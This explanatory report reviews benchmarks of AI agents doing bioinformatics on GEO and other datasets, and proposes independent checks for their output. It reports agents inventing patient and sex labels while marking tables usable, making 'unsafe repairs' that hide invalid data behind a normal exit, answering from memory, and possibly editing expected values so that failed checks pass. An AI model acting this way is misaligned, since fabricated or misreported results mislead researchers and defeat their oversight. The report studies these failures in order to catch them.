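One of their examples concerns DNA methylation, a chemical mark that mostly occurs at CpG sites, where the base C comes before a G. The opposite DNA strand also has this pair at the same position, so the program Bismark can write two rows for one site. Some agents counted these rows as two sites. If an analysis requires at least ten reads per site, a site with six reads on one strand and five on the other should pass with 11, but both rows fail when counted separately, and the code runs either way. An agent would make a similar mistake with the GEO study GSE256539 if it treated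 about 12 tissue regions from one lung as separate patients.

BioMysteryBench tests identification more directly. Its questions include which organ a set of cells came from, which gene a laboratory switched off, and which files come from the experiment and which from its controls. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the easier set, which suggests that agents can often identify a sample from the measurements alone.

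These tests largely leave out the decision not to use a dataset. Li and Ho require every GeneBench-Pro problem to have one answer that the data support, and Muralidharan and colleagues kept only problems whose answers they could reproduce from the files. The OmicsBench instructions tell agents to "commit to your best answer" and not to write "uncertain" when a subtask requires a value. An agent that never rejects a dataset could therefore do well on these tests, but in GenoTEX it would produce tables for 463 cohorts that the bioinformaticians left out.

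### Encoding the trait

None of the six benchmarks focuses on classifying patients as cases or controls from free-text notes. BixBench3's instructions specify which groups to compare, and the cells in OmicsBench's kidney example already have labels. BixBench3 agents can still mix up samples, but they don't have to decide whether a patient with cirrhosis counts as a case of hypertension.

scBench does require agents to label cells, and the eight models averaged only 34.9% on those problems. But they had to recognize cell types from gene or protein measurements, which takes different skills from interpreting a submitter's abbreviations.

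The closest parallel is a GeneBench-Pro problem about an invented disease gene, DRX1. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a harmful version of the gene. To estimate the risk that remains after one parent tests negative, the agent first has to decide who in the dataset is a carrier. A real deletion in the gene makes someone a carrier, but a similar signal from a duplicated stretch of DNA does not. Two markers on the same copy of the chromosome count only once.

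These decisions affect everything that follows. In the correct solution, a person of African ancestry who tests negative still has a 3.96% chance of being a carrier. The risk to a child is 0.277%, which implies that about 28% of potential partners are carriers:

0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.00277

An agent that counts the duplicated DNA as a deletion will get these figures wrong, much as an agent with the wrong trait column gets the wrong list of genes. But the DRX1 data have neat columns for ancestry and family history, so the agent doesn't have to extract those from someone's notes.

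Better scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that agents have become better at encoding traits, the step where GEO agents seem to lose the most accuracy.

### Choosing a method

Agents do much better on routine steps than on those that require judgment. In scBench, average accuracy was 70.4% for normalization, which makes measurements from different cells comparable, and 27.0% for differential expression, which finds genes whose expression differs between groups. The best model reached 41.4% on differential expression.

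The OmicsBench results give some idea of what goes wrong. Some agents added cutoffs that the subtask hadn't mentioned. Others wrote their own list of candidate genes and tested only those, so they couldn't find any others. Many took a fixed number of top genes from every group when the subtask asked for the few that set each group apart. If the answer key has five genes and an agent submits 50 that include all five, recall is 100% but precision is 10%, for an F1 of 18%.

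Some of these disagreements may be a matter of convention, like the disputed definition of hypertension in GenoTEX. If a subtask requires "the few genes" without giving a number, one careful analyst might submit five and another fifteen. Shaked and Nagisetty have released only three of the 97 tasks, to keep the rest out of future models' training data, so outsiders can't check how often this happens.

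The other benchmarks reduce this problem in different ways. Koch and colleagues specify the method, Workman and colleagues accept a range of answers, and Li and Ho simulate data so they can check that plausible but wrong methods give clearly different results. Agents still fail often on all three, which suggests that their low scores on GEO data don't come only from GenoTEX's conventions.

The reference answers in GeneBench-Pro can also be wrong. Outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems and found several faults, including a reference solution that implemented a standard method incorrectly. Li and Ho corrected the affected problems, except for two that they withdrew. But 47 of the 129 problems in the final benchmark had no outside review.

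Li and Ho describe a gap between "noticing and acting" in the models' work. In one problem, the agent must estimate the amount of a protein from six of its fragments, called peptides. Two of the peptides give misleading results that depend on a person's genes. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between laboratory plates but then averaged all six peptides, while GPT-5.6 Sol found the two misleading ones and left them out.

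GenoMAS had the same problem with the GEO study GSE71994. It noted that both groups were patients but still saved the table as usable.

Small error rates compound when an analysis requires several correct decisions. The median GeneBench-Pro problem requires six. An agent that gets each decision right 81% of the time, independently of the others, will get all six right only 28% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Li and Ho's paper.

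### Mistakes that carry over

On GEO data, a wrong trait column spoils the regression that uses it. OmicsBench offers some evidence of the same effect, because every agent scored lower on subtasks that built on its earlier answers. But these subtasks may just be harder. Giving agents the correct earlier answers would distinguish between the two explanations, as the test with expert-cleaned data did for GenoTEX.

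The BixBench3 results are less consistent with a steady build-up of errors. Averaged over all models, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those made one step later and 24% of those made after that. If early mistakes were the main problem, the files made one step later should not have done best. The difference may come from the kinds of files in each group, since a large table of counts has to match in many more places than a short list of genes.

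### Reporting the result

Sometimes an agent finds the right answer and then submits a different one. Muralidharan and colleagues saw this in seven EpiBench problems when they reviewed GPT-5.5's work on two types of data. In four of the seven, the correct answer appeared in the agent's output before it chose a more familiar default or a result that fit biological expectations.

Partly correct answers were also common. Across all EpiBench agents, 68.2% of individual answer fields were correct, but only 31.0% of attempts had every field right.

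Claude Opus 5 lost points in BixBench3 for naming columns incorrectly. One task required names such as "col0_tpm", but Opus 5 used its own labels, such as "Col-0", so the grading program treated the columns as missing. Opus 5 made format errors in three of the 20 tasks and finished seventh, with a score of 0.41. When Koch and colleagues leave those three tasks out for every model, it comes second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

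This resembles the GEO tables that had probe numbers for column names, although the mistake is less serious because a biologist can understand "Col-0", the name of a common laboratory strain of the plant *Arabidopsis*, but not 7892501. OmicsBench is less strict about gene names. Its grading programs accept synonyms, such as PD-L1 or B7-H1 for CD274, so the benchmark can't detect an agent that leaves outdated gene symbols in a table.

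Made-up results are a more serious problem. BixBench3's category for synthetic output would include GenoMAS's random patient labels, and OmicsBench's similar category also covers values written from memory. Answers from memory can be harder to spot than random ones, because a biologist may find a list of textbook marker genes for a cell type convincing even though the agent never looked at the data.

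### Pipelines that agents finish without a special harness

Several of these benchmarks also provide evidence that general-purpose agents can now carry out long biological analyses. BixBench3 runs a single agent in a simple loop with a command line, a Python tool, a text editor and controlled web access. It has no built-in workflows for different types of data. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 48% of the requested files from raw data, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reproduced 47%. However, the prompts contain detailed instructions on methods, so the agents had to follow an analysis plan rather than devise one.

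Switching between general-purpose harnesses also made little difference. In OmicsBench, Claude Opus 5's score changed by at most 0.02 when it ran in Claude Code instead of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, as did GPT-5.6 Sol's when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. In EpiBench, GPT-5.5 scored 45.0% in a harness called Pi and 39.9% in Codex, and the difference was smaller for GPT-5.4. None of these comparisons included a specialized harness like GenoMAS, so they don't show whether one would still help.

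The strongest results come from questions with short, factual answers. Anthropic cites CompBioBench, a set of 100 problems from Genentech and Roche, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81%. It also describes its models as on par with human experts on its own benchmark, BioMysteryBench. The 76 easier questions in BioMysteryBench are those that at least one of up to five experts answered correctly, so a typical expert might not answer all of them.

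Small mistakes may also matter less for such questions. Thousands of genes can indicate that a sample comes from the liver, so an agent that loses 5% of them will probably still get the answer right. In GenoTEX, the answer is a list of genes, so losing 5% of the genes can change it.

Agents were also less consistent on the harder BioMysteryBench questions. Each model tried every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 answered correctly at least once, it got 86% right in at least four of the five attempts. For the 23 questions that the experts could not answer, the same share was 44%. A researcher who runs an agent once on a hard problem therefore can't assume it would find the same answer again.

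Progress has also been uneven. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of research workflows in several sciences, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%, up from 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On GeneBench-Pro, where the agent must decide for itself what is wrong with the data, the same change of model raised the score only from 32.3% to 37.1%.

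## Can a wrong dataset be caught before it is analysed?

Some mistakes in a cleaned dataset are easy to catch automatically. For example, a few lines of code can test whether a table's columns have the names of real genes. Wrong disease labels are harder to catch, because a table that codes patients as controls still has the right shape and plausible values. Catching wrong labels requires a written definition of a case or independent evidence about each sample.

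### Why a finished run proves so little

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is 0 if the program stopped normally. A script that wrongly labels every patient as healthy can still return 0, and so can one that hits an error, logs it and carries on. Coding agents often take a 0 to mean that a step worked, so they can miss these failures. Similarly, a saved file shows only that the program wrote something to disk.

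Software developers can run tests as well as check the exit code. Anthropic's *agents in biology* points out that a project's tests can check an agent's fix to a program within minutes, while biology has few checks that are both simple and meaningful.

### Corrupted files, decoys and long prompts

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on ten standard analyses, such as finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family. Its main measure was the completion rate, the share of an analysis's required steps that the agent finished. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 100%, Gemini 3 Pro 97%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both 92.5%. The best model with downloadable weights, GLM-4.7, reached 82.5% in the same harness. In the OpenCode harness, Gemini 3 Pro reached only 68%.

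A high completion rate doesn't mean that the results are right. The grader, GPT-5.1, saw the final table but only the names of the agent's other files and folders, and its instructions put completion ahead of correctness. When GPT-5.2 repeated nine of the tasks four times each, the items in its final tables had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.48 between runs. (The paper reports 0.43, apparently because it counts the tenth task, which ran only once, as zero.)

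Fa and colleagues then disturbed the tasks in three ways, again using GPT-5.2.

The agent noticed the corrupted inputs in seven of the ten tasks but often carried on anyway. In three of the seven it worked around the problem, for instance by downloading other reference files, and in a fourth it continued until a later program failed. It missed the corruption in the cystic fibrosis task, which is close to the problem with GEO data. The sample notes were scrambled and contradicted the prompt, yet the agent finished the analysis and reported a wrong result.

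The agent wrongly used a decoy file in two tasks. In one, which called for comparing certain bacterial genomes, it loaded every file whose name ended in ".genomic.fna", including the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched a database of viruses instead of bacteria. Choosing files by their endings could also go wrong with a GEO study that has several platforms, because each platform has its own series matrix file.

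Fa and colleagues lengthened the prompts by putting 808 to 1,877 words of related but unnecessary background before the instructions. The completion rate fell by an average of 28 percentage points. In three tasks it fell from 100% to zero, as the agent kept restating the task and then stopped. In another task it rose by 75 points, which suggests that some of these changes are due to chance.

Each disturbance had only one trial per task, so the numbers are rough. Still, like the GeneBench-Pro results, the agent's responses to damaged files show a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it.

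### Repairing data that cannot be repaired

Sometimes the only correct response to a broken file is to stop. In *FlowBench*, Kurjan and Cribbs (2026) gave 23 models pipelines with faults such as an empty input file or a truncated file of sequencing reads. Some of these faults had no valid fix. The paper calls a repair unsafe if it makes the program exit normally but leaves the data invalid.

In *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, Cribbs reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the unfixable faults, refusing to continue in 75% of cases and making no unsafe repairs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made unsafe repairs in 50% of cases, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 42%. These percentages would fit 12 trials per model, for example four faults with three runs each. If there were only 12 trials, a model that made no unsafe repairs could still have a true unsafe-repair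 rate of over 20%.

GenoMAS uses two of these models, o3 to review the code and Gemini 2.5 Pro to encode the trait. This is a reason not to rely on them to stop a bad run, though it doesn't prove that either model caused GenoMAS to invent patient labels.

A similar fault in GEO data would be a series matrix file whose download stopped halfway. An agent could delete the incomplete last row and save a table with half the genes missing. It should instead download the file again, or stop if it can't.

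The same models correctly declined every interpretation question that the evidence could not answer. Cribbs concludes that declining a question and halting a pipeline are separate skills. He recommends file checks that run independently of the language model, so the model cannot approve its own faulty output.

The system should also not simply ask the model to try again after a failed check. When Kurjan and Cribbs added such a retry to the planning stage, the share of structurally complete plans fell by 23.7 percentage points. The result is for analysis plans, not cleaned data, but it suggests that developers should test whether retries help.

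### Checks for a GEO dataset

The failures on GEO data suggest these checks:

| Check | How to do it | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | Look for the end marker in the original file, and for stray markers in the cleaned table | Interrupted downloads, leftover marker rows |
| Sample count | Compare the sample IDs with those in the original file and explain any that are missing | Lost or duplicated samples |
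| Case and control counts | Compare with numbers that a person worked out from the study's summary | Search terms that match nothing, misassigned groups |
| Probes mapped | Compare the number of probes that received a gene with the number that have one in the annotation table | Identifiers that fail to match, skipped conversion |
| Gene symbols | Calculate the share of gene columns whose names are official symbols | Probe numbers, outdated names, badly split names |
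| Recorded sex | Compare with the expression of sex-linked genes | Swapped samples, miscoded or invented sex |

A script outside the agent's control should run these checks, and someone should set the expected values before the agent starts. Otherwise, the agent could make a failed check pass by changing the expected values.

The mapping check must use the annotation table as its baseline because some probes have no known gene. If 80% of an array's probes have a known gene, mapping 80% is a perfect result, and a fixed requirement of 90% would reject every study that used that array.

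Here is how the checks would work on two wrong tables. One is a version of GSE117261 with probe numbers for column names, and the other is a version of the liver study GSE77627 with cirrhosis patients coded as controls. Both tables are otherwise correct.

| Check | Unmapped probes | Misassigned controls |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file | Pass | Pass |
| Sample count | Pass | Pass |
| Case and control counts | Pass | Fail, but only if the expected counts are 40 and 14 |
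| Probes mapped | Fail (0%) | Pass |
| Gene symbols | Fail (0%) | Pass |
| Recorded sex | Cannot run without gene names | Cannot run without recorded sex |

The unmapped probes are easy to catch, and nobody needs to know anything about the disease to do it.

The agent's 18 cases and 36 controls add up to all 54 samples, so checking the total does not reveal the misassigned controls. Of the checks, only the case count can reveal them, and only to someone who has already decided that cirrhosis counts as a case and therefore expects 40 cases.

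A more useful check prints each group with its size and the code it received:

- Normal liver: 14 samples, coded 0
- INCPH (high pressure in the portal vein without cirrhosis): 18 samples, coded 1
- Cirrhosis: 22 samples, coded 0

A researcher who knows what the study is for can read this in seconds and see that the third line may be wrong.

Liu and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tested, three further safeguards for GenoMAS: confirming that the cohort has real controls, confirming that it studies the right disease and species, and forbidding invented labels.

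### The right number of the wrong samples

A dataset can have the correct number of cases and still contain serious errors. In the epilepsy study from the bioinformaticians' training material, finding six positive samples didn't prove that they came from the six patients.

Suppose a study has six patients and nine controls, and the code joins the labels to the expression table by position, although the two list the samples in different orders. The table will still have six cases, but perhaps only three of them are patients. The correlation between these labels and the correct ones is

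(3 × 6 − 3 × 3) / (6 × 9) = 0.17

The count is perfect and the labels are nearly useless.

Joining by sample ID prevents this mistake. To catch similar ones, someone can look up a few samples in GEO and compare their descriptions with the labels. If three of the six cases are mislabelled, checking three at random will miss all the errors only 5% of the time (3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4). If only one is mislabelled, the same check will miss it half the time.

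### Comparing recorded sex with the genes

The expression data also provide some independent evidence of a donor's sex. The gene *XIST* is normally active only in people with two X chromosomes, while *RPS4Y1* and *KDM5D* are on the Y chromosome. A sample with high *XIST* and almost no *RPS4Y1* or *KDM5D* therefore probably came from a woman, so a male label suggests an error.

Toker, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Whose sample is it anyway?*, used these three genes to check 70 public human studies with 4,160 samples. They found at least one mismatch in 32 studies (46%), although only 83 samples (2%) were affected. Grinberg (2015), in *Highlight report*, reports that another group found labeling errors in 40% of 45 datasets.

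Most of these errors probably occurred before the data reached GEO. For 12 of the affected studies, Toker and colleagues could compare individual samples with the published article, and the sex labels in the article always matched those in GEO. They also examined four datasets that different laboratories had made from the same people's brain tissue. Two contained mismatches, but for different people, which suggests that someone had mixed up the samples rather than recorded a person's sex incorrectly.

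An agent can therefore copy every label correctly and still produce a table with the wrong patient's data in some rows. The number of mismatches helps identify the cause. One or two in a large study may well come from the original laboratory. If nearly every woman is labeled male, the cause is more likely the agent's code, which may have searched for "male" and matched "female".

This check could also have caught one of GenoMAS's worst failures. GenoMAS gave every sample in GSE90074 a random sex as well as a random disease label. About half of the assigned sexes should not match the samples' gene expression, far more than the 2% that Toker and colleagues found.

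The check has several limits:

- It can't detect a swap between two people of the same sex. In a study with equal numbers of men and women, that is about half of all random swaps.
- It needs a recorded sex for comparison. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* found none for 70.7% of human microarray samples in refine.bio, a collection of public expression data.
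- It produces false alarms. Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, predicted sex from nine genes and agreed with curated labels for 97% of samples. Some of the other 3% may be labeling errors, but others are probably wrong predictions. Some cancers also change the activity of *XIST*.
- It says nothing about whether the agent encoded the disease correctly.

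Other measurements can sometimes fill these gaps. *Molecular states during acute COVID-19 reveal distinct etiologies of long-term sequelae* compared genetic variants in RNA and DNA samples to find which came from the same person. This can reveal a swap between two women, but it requires sequencing data that a series matrix file doesn't contain.

In experiments on genetically altered animals, researchers can check directly which group a sample belongs to. *Common and distinct transcriptional signatures of mammalian embryonic lethality* looked for RNA from a marker gene inserted into the altered mice, and corrected the genotype of 30 of 1,098 samples. Most human diseases have no such marker. Checking patients against genes thought to change in their disease would also be partly circular, because the analysis is meant to find those genes.

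### GenoMAS's notes to reviewers

After cleaning a study, GenoMAS's agents write short notes for human reviewers and grade them as info, warning or error. Info notes describe routine results, such as "161 samples after preprocessing with 11741 genes". Warnings cover possible problems, such as a small sample. Errors cover failures that make a study unusable, such as an annotation table with no gene symbols.

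To catch wrong data, reviewers should start with the tables that GenoMAS saved as usable, even if the notes look harmless. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with the errors instead. This helps reviewers find studies that the system failed to clean, and possibly rescue some, but most of those studies are already out of the analysis.

Published notes show that GenoMAS gave the info grade to a cohort with only two cases among 32 samples. It gave the same grade to GSE123086, where it had kept the genes' database numbers instead of converting them to symbols. Those numbers are valid identifiers, but a program that looks for gene symbols would find none.

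The grades are also inconsistent. Missing trait data is a warning in the notes on GSE181339 and an error in those on GSE65399. A fixed rule would be more reliable, since a script can easily test whether a table has a trait column.

The notes are still useful because they record things the table doesn't show, such as GenoMAS's own statements that it had invented labels. Someone who read those notes would have known to discard the tables, but the system didn't act on them.

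### Brieflow-auto

Another approach is to give the agent less freedom. *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis* (Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes Brieflow-auto, a harness that runs an established analysis pipeline through Claude Code. The pipeline processes microscope images of cells in which researchers have altered different genes. A barcode in each cell identifies the altered gene.

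The researcher first describes the experiment and answers questions about anything missing. The agent then proposes settings, and the researcher approves the plan. The pipeline has seven stages, and each follows the same four steps:

1. The agent chooses settings within limits set by the developers.
2. A script rejects settings that the pipeline can't use.
3. The harness runs the stage. It can fix a few known problems, such as too little memory, but stops if it encounters an unfamiliar one.
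4. Another script compares the results with fixed quality thresholds and pauses the run if they fall short.

The agent is not allowed to change the pipeline's code or the thresholds during a run, or to guess facts that only the researcher knows. The harness records where every setting came from and whether each decision was made automatically, by the agent or by the researcher. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* recommends similar records, including failed attempts and repairs, so that other people can inspect and repeat an analysis.

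Di Bernardo and colleagues used Brieflow-auto to reanalyze five experiments that people had already analyzed by hand. It matched 3.8 to 39.2% more cells to a single gene with confidence than the manual analyses did. They caution that this measures how many cells the analysis could use, not whether it matched them correctly.

A sixth experiment, which used a different microscope and design, provides better evidence for the checks. Di Bernardo and colleagues list 11 changes or groups of changes that the pipeline needed. Six of them addressed problems that had raised no error message but that a quality check or an audit found. One of these silent errors was a summary that added together all the wells in each column of a plate instead of covering each well separately. We can't know from the paper how many silent errors the checks missed.

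A similar harness for GEO could use tested code to read the files and convert the probes, leaving the agent to write only the function that encodes the trait. Before starting, the harness would ask the researcher who counts as a case. For GSE77627, one question about cirrhosis would have settled this.

### What the checks cost

None of these studies compares the same agent with and without data checks. Removing the code reviewer from GenoMAS greatly lowered the system's score, but that reviewer is another language model, and much of its benefit came from getting code to run. A direct test would be to plant known errors in correct GEO tables, then count how many the checks catch and how many correct tables they reject.

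False alarms could take up much of a reviewer's time. Toker and colleagues' results suggest that if a single sex mismatch stopped the analysis, a person would have to check nearly half of the studies with recorded sex. It would be more practical to flag one or two mismatches in the notes and stop only when there are many.

There is little evidence on how much time people spend on this work. Brieflow-auto has 212 settings per experiment, but in the two reanalyses with surviving records, the researcher had to answer only six questions in one and nine in the other. Di Bernardo and colleagues did not measure how long it took to answer them or to build the harness. Liu and colleagues do not report how long it takes to review GenoMAS's notes.

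For GEO data, the automated checks should take seconds or minutes per study, so most of the time would go to reviewing the trait labels. If a researcher needed five minutes to read a study's summary and the list of groups and codes, reviewing all 913 cohorts that Liu and colleagues count in GenoTEX would take about 76 hours, or roughly two working weeks. Five minutes is a guess, and studies like GSE77627 would take longer. But even at 15 minutes per study, one person could finish in about six weeks, while nine bioinformaticians needed 20 weeks to do the full analysis by hand.
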